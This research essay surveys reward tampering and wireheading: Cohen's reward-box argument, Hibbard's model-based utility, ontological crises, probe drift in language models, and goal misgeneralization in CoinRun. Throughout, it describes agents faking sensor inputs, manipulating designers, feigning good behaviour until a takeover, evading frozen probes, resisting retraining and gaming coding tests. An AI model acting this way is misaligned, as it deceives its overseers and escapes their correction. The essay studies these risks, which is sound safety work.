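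The same restraint can apply to an agent with a protected reward function, depending on who uses which sensor. Imagine a cleaning robot with a single camera, which guides the robot and also supplies the reward function. If the robot tapes a picture of a clean floor over the lens, it gets full marks for cleanliness until it falls down the stairs. In Everitt and colleagues' diagrams, the observation affects reward directly, but it also affects reward through the agent's next action:

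Oₜ → Aₜ → Rₜ₊₁

An agent that falsifies its observation raises its reward directly, but it then chooses its next action with worse information, which may lower its reward.

If the designer gives the reward function its own ceiling camera, the robot can tape the picture over that camera and still see the stairs, the charger and anyone coming to check on it. It gains as much from tampering as before but no longer loses information. Everitt and colleagues conclude that separate observations strengthen the net incentive to tamper.

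A designer could easily add the second camera for security, just as a company hires an outside auditor. It may help if the camera is out of the robot's reach. The analysis covers only what the agent stands to gain, so the designer has to weigh a stronger motive to mislead the reward function against a possibly smaller opportunity to do so.

Making the agent share a sensor with the reward function is a weak safeguard against tampering. The agent in the fake-diamond grid shares its view with the reward function, but tampering is still its best plan because it has nothing left to look for once it reaches the goal area. An agent with a good memory or another source of information would also lose little by covering the sensor.

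### Locks and encryption

Engineers can also try to remove the opportunity to tamper with the reward function. Doug Lenat did this with Eurisko, a program he developed in the late 1970s that made discoveries by changing its own heuristics and goals. *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (Yampolskiy, 2014) recounts how one of its rules earned a very high rating by searching for highly rated rules and putting itself on the list of rules that had proposed them. On some nights, Eurisko changed its standards to value making no errors as highly as making new discoveries, and met the new standard by doing nothing until morning. Lenat's solution was to separate the code for the reward function from the code that Eurisko could modify.

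Yampolskiy thinks hiding, encrypting or hard-wiring the reward function is likely to work for early systems and those below human level, but to backfire with superintelligent ones. An agent without access to its reward function may be less capable than an unrestricted one, which gives developers a reason to remove the barrier. A superintelligent agent would probably break through the security or get a third party to do it. If it realized that its designers had deliberately limited its access, it might try to influence them by any means necessary.

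Even unbreakable encryption would not stop input tampering. It can guarantee that an image came from a particular camera and was not altered on the way, but an agent could put a photograph of a diamond in front of the lens and the image would still pass both checks. To prevent this, engineers would have to guard the scene as well as the camera, and the agent usually works in that scene. Everitt and colleagues point out that checking whether an agent has completed any non-trivial task in the real world takes a highly complex mechanism, which gives the agent many places to interfere. They doubt that isolation or encryption will hold indefinitely, but this, like Yampolskiy's view, is an unproven prediction about future agents.

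Preventing weak agents from tampering with their reward can make a large difference to their performance. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) reports a test in which some agents had an extra "reset" action that let them tamper with their reward. Agents without it solved the task in all 20 training runs, and agents with it in only 4 of 20. The mean score was 0.829 without the action and 0.136 with it. It is less clear that the agents had learned to cheat, because late in training they used the reset on only 7.9% of steps, compared with 14.3% if they had picked actions at random.

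### The number on the box

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably tamper with its reward even if its designers could measure exactly what they want. Cohen and Hutter explain the idea in The Conversation with a magic box that is never wrong and that nobody can corrupt. The box displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1, and a camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as reward.

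The agent has to work out where its reward comes from. One hypothesis is that reward equals the number on the box, and another is that it equals the number the camera records. Both fit the agent's experience so far. To test them, the agent can put a piece of paper with a different number on it between the box and the camera. If the box shows 0.4, the paper shows 0.9, and the agent receives 0.9, the first hypothesis is false. From then on, the agent tries to maximize the number the camera records.

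The designers meant the reward as a message about the state of the world. If an agent suspects that they only wanted the message to be sent, it will never find evidence against this, because every reward it receives is also a message. Cohen and colleagues write that the agent "can never disambiguate the message from the referent".

In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen goes through the six assumptions behind the argument:

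1. The agent forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
3. It does not start out with an overwhelming bias toward the hypothesis its designers prefer.
4. It can test the hypotheses cheaply.
5. With a rich enough choice of actions, it is probably possible to gain lasting control over the reward.
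6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a less capable opponent if winning is possible.

The first four lead the agent to cover the lens with the piece of paper. The last two make this cheating dangerous, because the agent can always do more to make sure that nothing disturbs the paper. An agent that values nothing but reward would use any amount of energy to raise its chance of perfect reward from 99.9999% to 99.99999%, and people need some of that energy to grow food.

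Small-scale tampering would be a poor plan for such an agent, because people would notice and switch the agent off. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that an agent expecting much more reward after a takeover might pursue its task beforehand only to avoid suspicion, in which case its designers would learn little from years of good service.

### Ways out of the argument

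Cohen thinks the third assumption fails for an agent that only plays chess. The hypothesis "reward comes from winning" is far simpler than one involving planet Earth, a computer and a simulated chessboard, so the agent would never test the more complex one. An agent that already needs a detailed model of cameras and computers for its work can represent the unwanted hypothesis with little added complexity.

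Designers could try to create the right bias by covering the camera themselves during training and pressing a button to signal that the resulting rewards don't count. But the agent could then adopt the slightly more complicated and equally undesirable hypothesis that reward equals what the camera sees unless someone presses the button. Cohen suggests that enough such exceptions might make the undesirable hypothesis too complicated for the agent to consider, and would like others to study whether this could work.

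The fourth assumption fails if the agent cares only about the near future, since even a short experiment then takes up much of the time it cares about. But this time limit has to hold, and an agent built to maximize reward over the next hour might find a way to break the clock in an hour and a half. Cohen says the designer should therefore ask how long it would take to break the clock, rather than how long it would take to seize power.

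To undermine the fifth assumption, Cohen proposes shutting the agent in a sealed room with the operator who gives the rewards. The agent can only display text, and its objective counts only rewards received before the door opens. Any sign of a leak ends the episode early. The agent might still flatter or manipulate the operator into rewarding bad answers, but it would gain nothing from events outside the room after the operator leaves. Unlike in the usual arrangement, the barrier surrounds the agent and leaves the reward exposed. The drawback is that the rest of the world benefits only from what the operator understands and carries out.

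Physical protections for the reward channel do less to weaken the argument. When an interviewer suggested tamper-proof wires and a Faraday cage, Cohen replied that tampering is already very hard in the model, since the agent would have to take over the world to get away with it. Other AI systems might not guard the channel reliably either. If they also want reward, the agent can offer to secure maximum reward for all of them, and they would have no reason to refuse.

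The most basic objection is that trained agents may not seek reward at all, because training can select behaviour that earns reward without making the agent care about reward. Cohen replies that an agent facing one unfamiliar video game after another must treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence of what it should do, and could then interfere with that observation. This reply is strongest for agents that have to discover their goals as they work, and Cohen accepts that an agent trained for a narrow task may not need to do so.

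### Scoring the whole history

The fake-diamond trick works because the reward function's only input is the latest picture of the goal area. A function whose input was everything the agent had seen and done would also receive a record of its visits to the special tile. Dewey's observation-utility maximizer relies on this kind of full history. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Dewey argues that tampering with a sensor leaves evidence in the agent's history, and that a "properly designed" utility function would then treat the sensor's reports as unreliable.

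Everitt and colleagues show that a suitable function exists whenever some deterministic policy, meaning one with no random choices, reliably performs the task (Claim 7). A complete history shows whether the agent has followed that policy so far, so the function can reward the agent only while it has done so. In the grid, the function would reward the agent for taking one step up, moving right and then stopping. The agent would get no reward for covering its view in fake diamonds.

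A designer who could write this function would already know which actions to take, and could program them directly without any learning. Designers use reinforcement learning so that the agent will find a good way of doing the task, so the function must reward success in many different forms. For a self-driving car, it must reward millions of genuine journeys but not the one in which the GPS receiver is wrong. The designer can penalize known tricks, such as visiting the tile that adds fake diamonds, but the GPS bug is dangerous because the designer doesn't know about it.

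The history usually must also include observations that reveal something about the outcome, because in an unpredictable or unfamiliar environment the same actions can succeed one day and fail the next. If every sensor gives the same reading whether or not the car has arrived, no function of its history can distinguish the two cases.

Long histories are also unwieldy, so a planning agent usually keeps a running summary of what its history implies about the world. Hibbard proposed applying the reward function to this summary instead of to the raw observations.

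## A fixed reward function that reads a changing world model

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard explains his proposal with an example about his dogs. They were out of sight as he wrote, but he was confident that they were in the kitchen, resting because he couldn't hear them, and reasonably happy. He points out that he based this judgement on his mental model of the world, built from past observations, and not on anything he could see at that moment. Someone who cares about dogs in this way has a reason to avoid being deceived about them. A film also deceives the eyes, but Hibbard knows that films are make-believe, so watching one doesn't change what he thinks is happening in the kitchen.

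An agent designed on this principle computes its utility in two steps. It infers a model of its environment from everything it has observed and done, and then applies its utility function to the states of that model. Because it is usually unsure what is really happening, it averages over the possibilities:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u(h, z), summed over z

Here h is the agent's history of actions and observations, q is its learned model, and z is one possible sequence of hidden states behind those observations.

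### Why deceiving the sensors stops paying

In one of Hibbard's two worked examples, the environment contains a true-or-false variable that keeps its value for four steps and is then reset at random. The agent can see the variable and scores 1 each time it correctly guesses the next value. The agent can also overwrite its observation using a simple delusion box.

If the agent leaves its observation alone, it guesses correctly on three of every four steps and half the time on the fourth, for an average of 0.875. If it keeps overwriting the observation, it loses track of the variable and averages 0.5, so it chooses not to overwrite it. If the utility function had compared each guess with the observation, the agent could have set the observation to "true", guessed "true" every time and scored a perfect 1.

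The agent has to learn that the variable and the observation are different. It can do this by overwriting the observation for a step or two and then stopping. The old value comes back, so something other than the observation must have been storing it.

In the other example, the agent has to guess a variable that it never sees. It can infer this variable from two that it does see, but the environment departs from its usual pattern on 1% of steps, so an agent that stops looking gradually loses track. The agent's reason to keep its sensors accurate depends on this unpredictability because, as Hibbard notes, an agent with an accurate model of a fully predictable environment gains nothing from further observation.

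Hibbard offers these examples as a demonstration, not as a proof about a broad class of agents. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states more generally that an agent has no incentive to deceive itself if its utility depends only on the part of the world's state that its self-deception does not affect. A footnote adds that Hibbard considers his proposal "different in spirit".

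Everitt and colleagues apply the proposal to the grid in which an agent can fill its view with fake diamonds. If the agent tries to add a fifth fake, all the fakes disappear and its view clears. A model trained to predict future observations must therefore keep representing the real diamond even while fakes cover the view. A reward function that reads this part of the model can reward only the real diamond. But if the view could never clear, the model could stop representing the real diamond without ever making a wrong prediction, and the reward function would have no representation of it to read.

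### The same belief in a different code

To reward an agent for what it believes about diamonds, the reward function has to identify what represents diamonds in the agent's model. Hibbard suggests that designers write specifications, such as descriptions, pictures or sounds, for an algorithm to match with structures in the learned model. One of his examples is a utility function that returns 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. The agent has to learn which parts of its model correspond to John Smith and his health. If it finds no match, it may fail, or keep learning to try to find one. Hibbard also expects that a match may change as the agent learns more. He assumes that suitable matching algorithms exist and leaves the details to other research.

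Even a perfect initial match can go wrong later. Everitt and colleagues give the example of two models that both have 90% confidence that the world is in state 1 and not state 2. One model stores this belief as (0.9, 0.1) and the other as (0.1, 0.9). To see the effect on behaviour, suppose that in state 1 the diamond is in the goal area, that in state 2 it is not, and that the reward function pays the first number in the pair:

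| What the agent believes | First model | Reward | Second model | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is probably in the goal area | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.9 | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.1 |
| The diamond is probably elsewhere | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.1 | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.9 |

An agent that switches from the first model to the second will start pushing the diamond out of the goal area, even though its beliefs are as accurate as before, its sensors work, and nobody has changed its reward function. Locking the reward function would prevent a fix, because the function has to change along with the model to keep its meaning. The hard-wired cost module in an architecture proposed by the AI researcher Yann LeCun has the same problem, because it scores the states of a learned world model.

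The switch could result from tampering by the agent or simply from further training. A change-anticipating agent, which plans for how changes to itself will affect its later choices, can foresee that a new model would lead it to pursue something its present model and reward function rate badly. The path in the causal diagram runs through its own later action:

A₁ → new predictive model → A₂ → B₃ → R₃

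B₃ is the agent's later belief as its present model would represent it. Claim 8 is that if the reward function is fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions, such an agent may have an instrumental goal to preserve its predictive model, and so to stop improving its understanding of the world.

The agent could also preserve its objective by adjusting the reward function to match each change in its world model. But if the designer has locked the reward function, the agent can only protect its objective by limiting changes to the model. Separating the reward function from the model could therefore strengthen the agent's motive to stop learning.

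However, Hibbard suggests that agents of his kind may want to increase their ability to observe the world, since better information lets them score higher. A change-anticipating agent might then welcome a better camera but resist any retraining that would reorganize what it knows. Whether it accepts an update would depend on how much accuracy it expects to gain and how badly it expects the reward function to misread the new model. This conflict doesn't arise in Hibbard's own framework, where the agent learns its model automatically from its past and never chooses whether to update it.

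Claim 9 is that, under the same conditions, a change-ignoring agent, which plans as if its present model will guide all its later choices, has no instrumental goal to influence the model. It lets training continue, as a designer would usually want. But it also does nothing to keep the model and the reward function compatible, so after the switch it would push the diamond out of the goal area without having anticipated the change.

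Everitt and colleagues therefore say that belief-based rewards solve input tampering for this agent only if the reward function can accurately determine from the agent's beliefs whether the task is done. Otherwise, the agent may find beliefs that the function misinterprets. They are encouraged that an agent with no motive to tamper with its model leaves the relationship between the world and its beliefs stable. This makes the beliefs interpretable in principle, but ordinary training can still disturb the relationship.

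### When a better theory drops the concept

Swapping two numbers is a mild change, because every state in the old model still has an exact counterpart in the new one. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers what happens when there is no counterpart. An agent's ontology is the set of objects and states in its model. If a designer defines a goal in terms of one ontology and the agent then adopts a better one, the goal may no longer have a clear meaning, which de Blanc calls an ontological crisis.

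His example is an agent that knows only classical physics and whose goal is to keep part of a room at a certain temperature, with temperature defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent then learns quantum physics, its new model may not include atoms, and the agent would need another way to score its plans.

One solution is to define the goal in terms of the agent's sensory inputs, since the set of possible inputs stays the same when the agent's theory changes. AIXI works this way, but de Blanc finds this approach unsatisfactory because the agent may try to manipulate those inputs. A goal defined in terms of the world is less open to this manipulation, but it may not survive a change of theory.

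de Blanc's own proposal is to translate the goal. A mapping φ assigns to each state s of the new model a set of probabilities over the states o of the old one. The agent then scores the new state by its likely old equivalents:

U_new(s) = Σ φ(o | s) × U_old(o), summed over o

To find φ, a program searches for two mappings between the models, one in each direction, that make the models' predictions match as closely as possible. It translates a state of the new model into the old one, predicts the result of an action there, and translates the prediction back. The translated prediction should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The program makes the same comparison in the other direction and also checks that the two models predict similar sensor readings.

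de Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five positions. In the best of ten runs, the program matched the two ends with the old ends, and the positions next to them with their old counterparts. It split the new middle position almost evenly between the two old inner positions. The right-hand end kept its utility of 1 and everywhere else stayed at 0, as most people would expect.

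Other goals would be harder to translate. Suppose the agent had wanted to stand in the third position from the left, which was also the second from the right. Under the same mapping, the new fourth position gets a utility of 1 and the middle one about 0.5, so the agent goes to the fourth. In the old model, the same position satisfied both a designer who wanted the agent near the right-hand end and one who wanted it two steps from the left. The new fourth position satisfies only the first designer.

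de Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states and takes too much computation for large ones. It does depend on how the states behave and not on how they are labelled, so it should usually be able to undo a simple swap like the one from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9). But the program has to compute a new mapping each time the model changes. The locked reward function then depends on a translator that nobody can lock, and a mistake in the translator, or interference with it, can redirect the agent just as editing the reward function would.

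*Natural Latents* (2025) gives conditions that guarantee a concept has a translation when an old theory predicted two parts of the world correctly and a new theory explains how those parts are related. Roughly, the concept must capture all the information that the two parts give about each other, and we must be able to work it out from either part alone. The temperature of a well-stirred cup of tea is an example. We can measure it from any spoonful, and once we know it, one spoonful gives us almost no more information about the next. The paper also shows that the conditions are necessary for this guarantee.

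These conditions hold for an agent that controls a thermostat, but it is less clear whether they hold for health, fairness or anything else people would want a powerful agent to care about. Byrnes, in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, calls this line of research "not obviously doomed". But he knows of no concept that would stay precise in every future the agent could bring about, be safe for a powerful agent to pursue single-mindedly, and help society withstand rogue AI systems.

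### Fixed readers and trained networks

Experiments with language models show how much a representation can change during training. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers called activations, and researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to detect a concept from them. If they then freeze the probe while the model keeps training, the probe is in much the same position as a fixed reward function that reads a changing world model.

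In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) compared a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, with a version trained further with reinforcement learning. In both, a single direction in the space of activations separated reasoning questions from factual ones almost perfectly, but the direction had turned by about 63 degrees on average (a cosine similarity of roughly 0.45). The distinction was easy to preserve, since a classifier using only the words of the questions did nearly as well. Nabi also fitted new probes after training, so the study doesn't show how a probe fitted before training would have performed.

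Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested whether a probe fitted before training still worked afterward. They trained a language model with 3 billion parameters to judge whether a conclusion follows from a set of facts and rules. Training rewarded the model for answering "derivable" even without a valid proof, and in some runs it came to give this answer almost every time. In those runs, the probe could still separate derivable from underivable problems along its original direction, but with its original cutoff it classified 55–98% of the underivable problems as derivable. In runs where the model stayed honest, the same probe and cutoff were 91–99.6% accurate. The fixed probe therefore failed in the runs where a designer would most have needed it, although the model's activations still contained the right answer.

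That probe played no part in the reward. When a probe does supply the training signal, the model can also learn to exploit it. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes language models trained to lower the score of a probe that detects harmful content. With a frozen probe, the models learned to shift their activations to the harmless side of the probe's boundary while still giving harmful answers. When the researchers kept updating the probe as the model changed, harmful answers became much less common. Each update used the same labelled examples, so the examples stayed fixed while the probe changed to keep matching their labels.

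The models' behaviour improved, but sometimes in ways a designer might not expect. They rarely refused harmful requests but often reinterpreted them. One model, asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, said that a "bomb" is an exceptionally tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas.

Another option is to freeze the network that the probe reads. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained a model to retract or correct its own false claims. A frozen copy of the original model processed each retraction or correction, and probes on the copy's activations supplied the main part of the reward. Because the copy never changed, the probes could not go out of date. The full system, which also monitored the model's answers and picked the best of 32 attempted corrections, reduced false claims by 58%. Ten percentage points of this reduction came from the model making fewer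 false claims in the first place.

After 360 steps of training, the probes worked about as well on the model's activations as they had before. Prasad and colleagues accept that the model might learn to evade the probes with further optimization. Still, their result suggests that a fixed reader can keep working through a limited amount of training, especially when training doesn't act directly on the activations it reads.

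Freezing the agent's own world model would hurt its performance more. *Vision-Language Agents Can Learn in Their Own Latent Worlds* (2026) reports that agents trained partly on imagined experience improved more when the researchers kept updating the world model. As an agent's behaviour changes, it reaches situations unlike those the original model learned from. The survey *World Models* (2026) lists drift in the learned representation during training as an open challenge for such systems. A designer who wants a capable agent will therefore usually have to let the model change and find some way to keep the reward function working as it does.

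### Rewards that depend on thoughts

Byrnes thinks the human brain may have a way for a fixed reward function to read a changing world model. He calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on the agent's visible behaviour and the state of the world, and "non-behaviorist" if it also depends on what the agent is thinking. Hibbard's proposal is non-behaviorist. The reward in *Features as Rewards* uses probes but is still behaviorist, because it depends only on the text that the trained model produces.

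To illustrate the difference, Byrnes imagines that an all-powerful being offers him a deal. If he presses a button, a planet of billions of happy aliens will be destroyed and his spouse will get a small bubble tea. The aliens are too far away to ever affect him, and nobody will find out. He refuses because the thought of their suffering is as unpleasant to him as stubbing his toe. A behaviorist reward would not penalize an AI for such a thought. If the AI broke rules without being caught, it would receive no penalty, and training would teach it that breaking rules in secret is worthwhile.

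A person might care about anyone, even aliens, so the brain cannot have an innate list of whom to care about. Byrnes suggests that it starts with crude built-in detectors for human faces, voices and touch. When these respond, they train a second detector to recognize signs of other people in the brain's world model. When nobody is present, the second detector stops learning but continues to operate, so just thinking of a friend can trigger it and produce compassion.

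If the detector learned constantly, it would treat each thought of an absent friend as a false alarm, since no face or voice would confirm it. It would gradually stop responding to such thoughts, and people would learn that they could harm absent friends without feeling bad. Pausing the updates when nobody is present prevents this, and resuming them when someone is present lets the detector adjust to changes in the world model. In this respect it resembles the updated probes in the language-model experiments, with real people in place of labelled examples.

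Much of this is conjecture. Byrnes says that the innate reaction the detector predicts is hypothesized, and that his account of compassion is oversimplified and incomplete. His theory is also about brains, and the "brain-like" AI he wants to apply it to does not exist yet. He does not think that making rewards depend on thoughts is enough to make an AI safe. Curiosity is such a reward, and he thinks it makes the problem worse.

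Pausing updates can also preserve mistakes. Byrnes thinks a similar mechanism may explain why some people stay afraid of harmless garden spiders. The idea of a spider triggers the fear, and nothing in the brain independently signals that the fear was unjustified. Thousands of encounters may not correct the fear, and the person may need carefully designed exposure therapy.

The detector also has to respond to things that were not in its training, such as the aliens. Byrnes says that people handle unfamiliar cases by thinking them over and repeatedly consulting their social instincts. An AI that had been given only a desire for "human flourishing" would have no such instincts to consult. Its concept of flourishing would change as it learned more, which Byrnes compares to building on shifting sand. The AI might form new preferences almost at random, or dislike every option and do nothing. It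 might also replace the old concept with new ones that it has no feelings about, and become indifferent to people.

A reader disputes this contrast in a comment on the essay, arguing that language models such as Claude Opus can already reason about unfamiliar cases using moral intuitions they picked up in training. The reader also argues that people learn much of their morality from culture, pointing out that for most of history, people who saw slaves suffer every day did not object to slavery, even though their built-in detectors should have been working.

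## How learned values differ from a fixed reward

The reward function doesn't choose the agent's actions, even if nobody can edit it, its inputs are accurate, and it reads the right concepts in the agent's world model. In an actor-critic agent, the reward feeds into the temporal-difference error, the error adjusts the critic and the actor, and the actor picks what to do. The reward function therefore influences an action only through changes it has already caused in the learned parts. If the agent stops learning when it is released, its developers could then delete the reward function without changing the agent's behavior.

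What the agent seeks depends on what its critic and actor have learned in training, and they learn only from situations the agent has encountered.

### Inherited goals and learned actions

David Ackley and Michael Littman's *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (1991) describes an early model of a fixed objective guiding a learner. Simulated creatures lived in a grid world with plants to eat and carnivores to avoid. Each creature inherited two small neural networks. The evaluation network rated the creature's situation, and its connections stayed fixed for life. The action network chose moves, and learning changed its connections from their inherited starting values. Learning made a move more likely if the rating rose afterward and less likely if it fell. Evolution, rather than a programmer, determined what the creatures found good, because those that survived and reproduced passed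 on both networks, with mutations.

Populations that could both learn and evolve did better than populations that could do only one, and some survived the simulation's full million steps. In one successful population, selection at first preserved the genes for evaluating food. Later it preserved the genes for food-related actions more strictly, as creatures began to be born with behaviour their ancestors had to learn. When Ackley and Littman ran a well-adapted population far beyond the original time limit, it eventually died out.

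The evaluation network was only a stand-in for survival and reproduction, and learning could in principle work against both. Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008), who also combined evolution with reinforcement learning, point out that learning can weaken a creature's preference for any action, including mating. They suggest investigating whether a creature could unlearn reproduction during its lifetime.

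### The agents that ran past the coin

An agent can learn a different objective from the fixed one it is trained on, even when the fixed one is exactly right. In CoinRun, a simple video game, the agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin, which ends the episode. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they then put the coin in random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

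This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent in unfamiliar conditions keeps its skills but pursues a goal other than the one its reward function encodes, so it earns little reward. By contrast, the robot that tipped over recycling boxes earned a lot of reward for something its designer didn't want.

In training, running right and getting the coin always went together, so the agent would have earned the same rewards by pursuing either goal. Byrnes also describes a "finders keepers" effect in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, in which a desire that accurately predicts a set of rewards stops changing because there are no more prediction errors to change it. An agent that reaches every coin by running right therefore has little prediction error to change its desire to run right.

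Changing the training levels corrected the agents' behavior without any change to the reward function. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agents became much better at seeking it out. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level could then find coins anywhere. The problem was harder to correct in mazes. Agents trained with cheese always in the upper right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere, and agents kept relying on location until the cheese had appeared across quite a large region in training.

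Scores can hide the problem, because an agent running right picks up any coin in its path. In the follow-up study *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference could come from the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. The study also tested an agent that kept learning in the new levels without receiving reward information there. This agent went back for the coin in a situation where the standard agent stayed stuck.

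Langosco and colleagues also produced errors unrelated to position. They trained one agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned to follow colour more than shape. Another agent earned reward only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In testing, there were twice as many keys as chests, but the agent still went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. It had learned to pursue keys for their own sake, rather than only as a means of opening chests.

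An agent that scores badly may have the wrong goal, or it may simply be lost. To tell these apart, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the agent's route τ:

p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) × η(R), summed over possible goals R

p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) × η(d), summed over possible devices d

One calculation compares how well goal-directed agents and "devices" explain a system's behavior. A device is a fixed rule that chooses an action from the current observation without pursuing a goal. The calculation gives each goal and each device a prior probability. If the system earns little reward but its behavior is more probable under the agent explanation than the device explanation, it is competently pursuing something else. In a test grid, the probability of coming from a goal-directed agent was 0.9999 for routes that led reliably to the goal's old position and 0.0674 for routes that mostly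 wandered at random. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in large environments, so it can't determine what goals a language model has.

### What the critic valued and what the actor did

In the CoinRun agents, the actor and critic shared the part of the network that processes the picture. To find out what the critic had learned, Langosco and colleagues recorded its output for 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin. The critic gave a much higher value to the end of the level than to anywhere else, and the coin made no discernible difference.

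They then let the agent pass through the end wall, which the critic valued highly even though the reward function rewarded the coin. If the actor had been following the critic's values, it should have stopped at the wall or turned back to it. Instead, it kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall.

Training had never separated these three, because every episode ended at the coin, in front of the wall. Langosco and colleagues add that this kind of mismatch could cause problems even if the critic had learned the true values perfectly. A designer who protects the reward function and checks the critic may still not know what the actor will do.

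### Whether reward becomes the goal

These agents didn't end up pursuing reward. In 2022 the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that we should expect this more generally, because reward shapes an agent but the agent need not end up caring about reward. For example, a person might train a robot by pressing a button each time it puts trash in a bin. When the person presses the button, the robot's network is processing trash, bins and the position of its arm, so the reward strengthens computations about those things. Once the robot learns that the button causes reward, it could seize the button, but training has never strengthened a tendency to pursue button presses. A robot that cares about putting trash away could also foresee that pressing the button repeatedly would train it to press buttons and leave trash on the floor.

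Some theorems guarantee that certain learning algorithms converge on the policy with the most reward, but only if the agent explores thoroughly. A robot that tried every possible action in the real world would soon destroy itself, so these theorems don't contradict Turner in practice.

Another objection is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner replies that training selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object in sight, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. Similarly, the coin in CoinRun was always at the end of the level during training, and the agents learned to go to the end of the level even when the coin was elsewhere.

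A robot might still hit the button by accident early in training and become more likely to hit it again. Turner advises keeping the button away from the robot until it can foresee what pressing it would do. So even on this view, separation is useful for protecting an agent's values while they are forming.

Byrnes reaches a similar but weaker conclusion. He thinks learning may give the reward signal itself some of the credit for a reward, but that credit is shared with food, friendship and everything else the agent was thinking about. He therefore expects at most a weak wireheading drive, in which the agent would like more reward, other things being equal. The signal may get even less credit if credit goes mainly to events slightly before the surprise. As a precaution, he suggests finding the agent's concept of its own reward signal and locking that concept's desirability at neutral.

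de Font Reaulx describes the underlying puzzle as a conflict between two demands on reward. It should be simple enough to correspond to the innate signals that drive learning, and it should also be something of basic value that the agent tries to achieve. A locked reward module can easily meet the first demand, but locking it does nothing to meet the second.

### What continued training strengthens

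Replies to Turner point to pressures that act on a system over long training. One comes from outside the agent, because the people who build these systems want them to get high reward. The title of *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* points to this pressure, though the piece accepts a somewhat narrower form of Turner's claims as true and important. Another pressure comes from meta-learning, in which training produces a network that does some learning of its own. A commenter on *When is reward ever the optimization target* argues that meta-learning makes Turner's thesis fail even for the simple training methods it was meant to cover. Cohen's agent that faces one unfamiliar video game after another would be an example, since it has to work out what earns points as it plays.

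*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* treats a trained system as a collection of tendencies that gain influence when the behaviour they cause leads training to reinforce them. Its example is a coding model whose reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from a learned judge. A model that aims only to write correct code will fail any faulty tests, so a model that also aims to pass them gets more reward, and continued training shifts influence toward that aim. A flawed reward function therefore puts the motives the developer intended at a disadvantage.

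This pressure could produce any of several replacements. Under this model, an AI that seeks reward would do as well as possible in training, but so could one that seeks some distant goal and behaves well to keep its influence, or one with many narrow habits that together earn the maximum reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that the reasons for expecting reward-seekers apply equally to AIs that seek other things close to reward. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* argues that motives that produce almost identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes after release. It also notes that the model leaves out the important question of what happens when an AI reflects on its own motives.

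Protecting the reward function affects which of these motives survive. Suppose a model has a motive to increase the reward number in its log files. If it edits the logs but the reward used in training stays the same, training does not reinforce the edit. If it can raise the logged number only by passing tests, it will pass them, and training will strengthen the motive. Preventing the model from editing the logs during training can therefore preserve a motive that would lead it to edit them later if it could.

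How far training pushes an AI toward maximizing reward depends on how long training lasts and what the AI tries. The behavioral selection model does not predict that AIs will reach the maximum reward. Many language models probably never happen to try some tricks that would have earned more reward, so they stay closer to what they learned from human text.

Language models also weaken Turner's original argument that reward could hardly become an agent's main goal because agents do not know about reward early in training. Language models have read about reward before reinforcement learning starts, so they can already have thoughts about it for training to strengthen. In *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner drops the argument and considers reward-seeking more likely than before, but still predicts that ordinary training will not produce it spontaneously.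 To meet the proposed test for reward-seeking, a system would have to interfere with the reward signal itself. It would also have to choose extra reward without doing the task over finishing the task without extra reward, more than 70% of the time and across many kinds of task.

By this standard, a model that passes a coding test by writing in the expected answers is gaming the task and doesn't necessarily care about reward. Turner cites an Anthropic experiment in which a model was gradually nudged toward changing its own reward function and did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. Commenters on the essay disagree. One suggests that OpenAI's o3 model wanted to "solve the task", where the task was closer to what earned reward than to what people intended. Another finds literal reward-seeking quite plausible. A third asks why the distinction matters, and the reply is that developers who were confident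 a model would seek literal reward would worry less about it learning the wrong goal and more about making the reward function hard to tamper with. Architectural separation is therefore most useful against agents that seek literal reward, which Turner thinks are the least likely kind to emerge.

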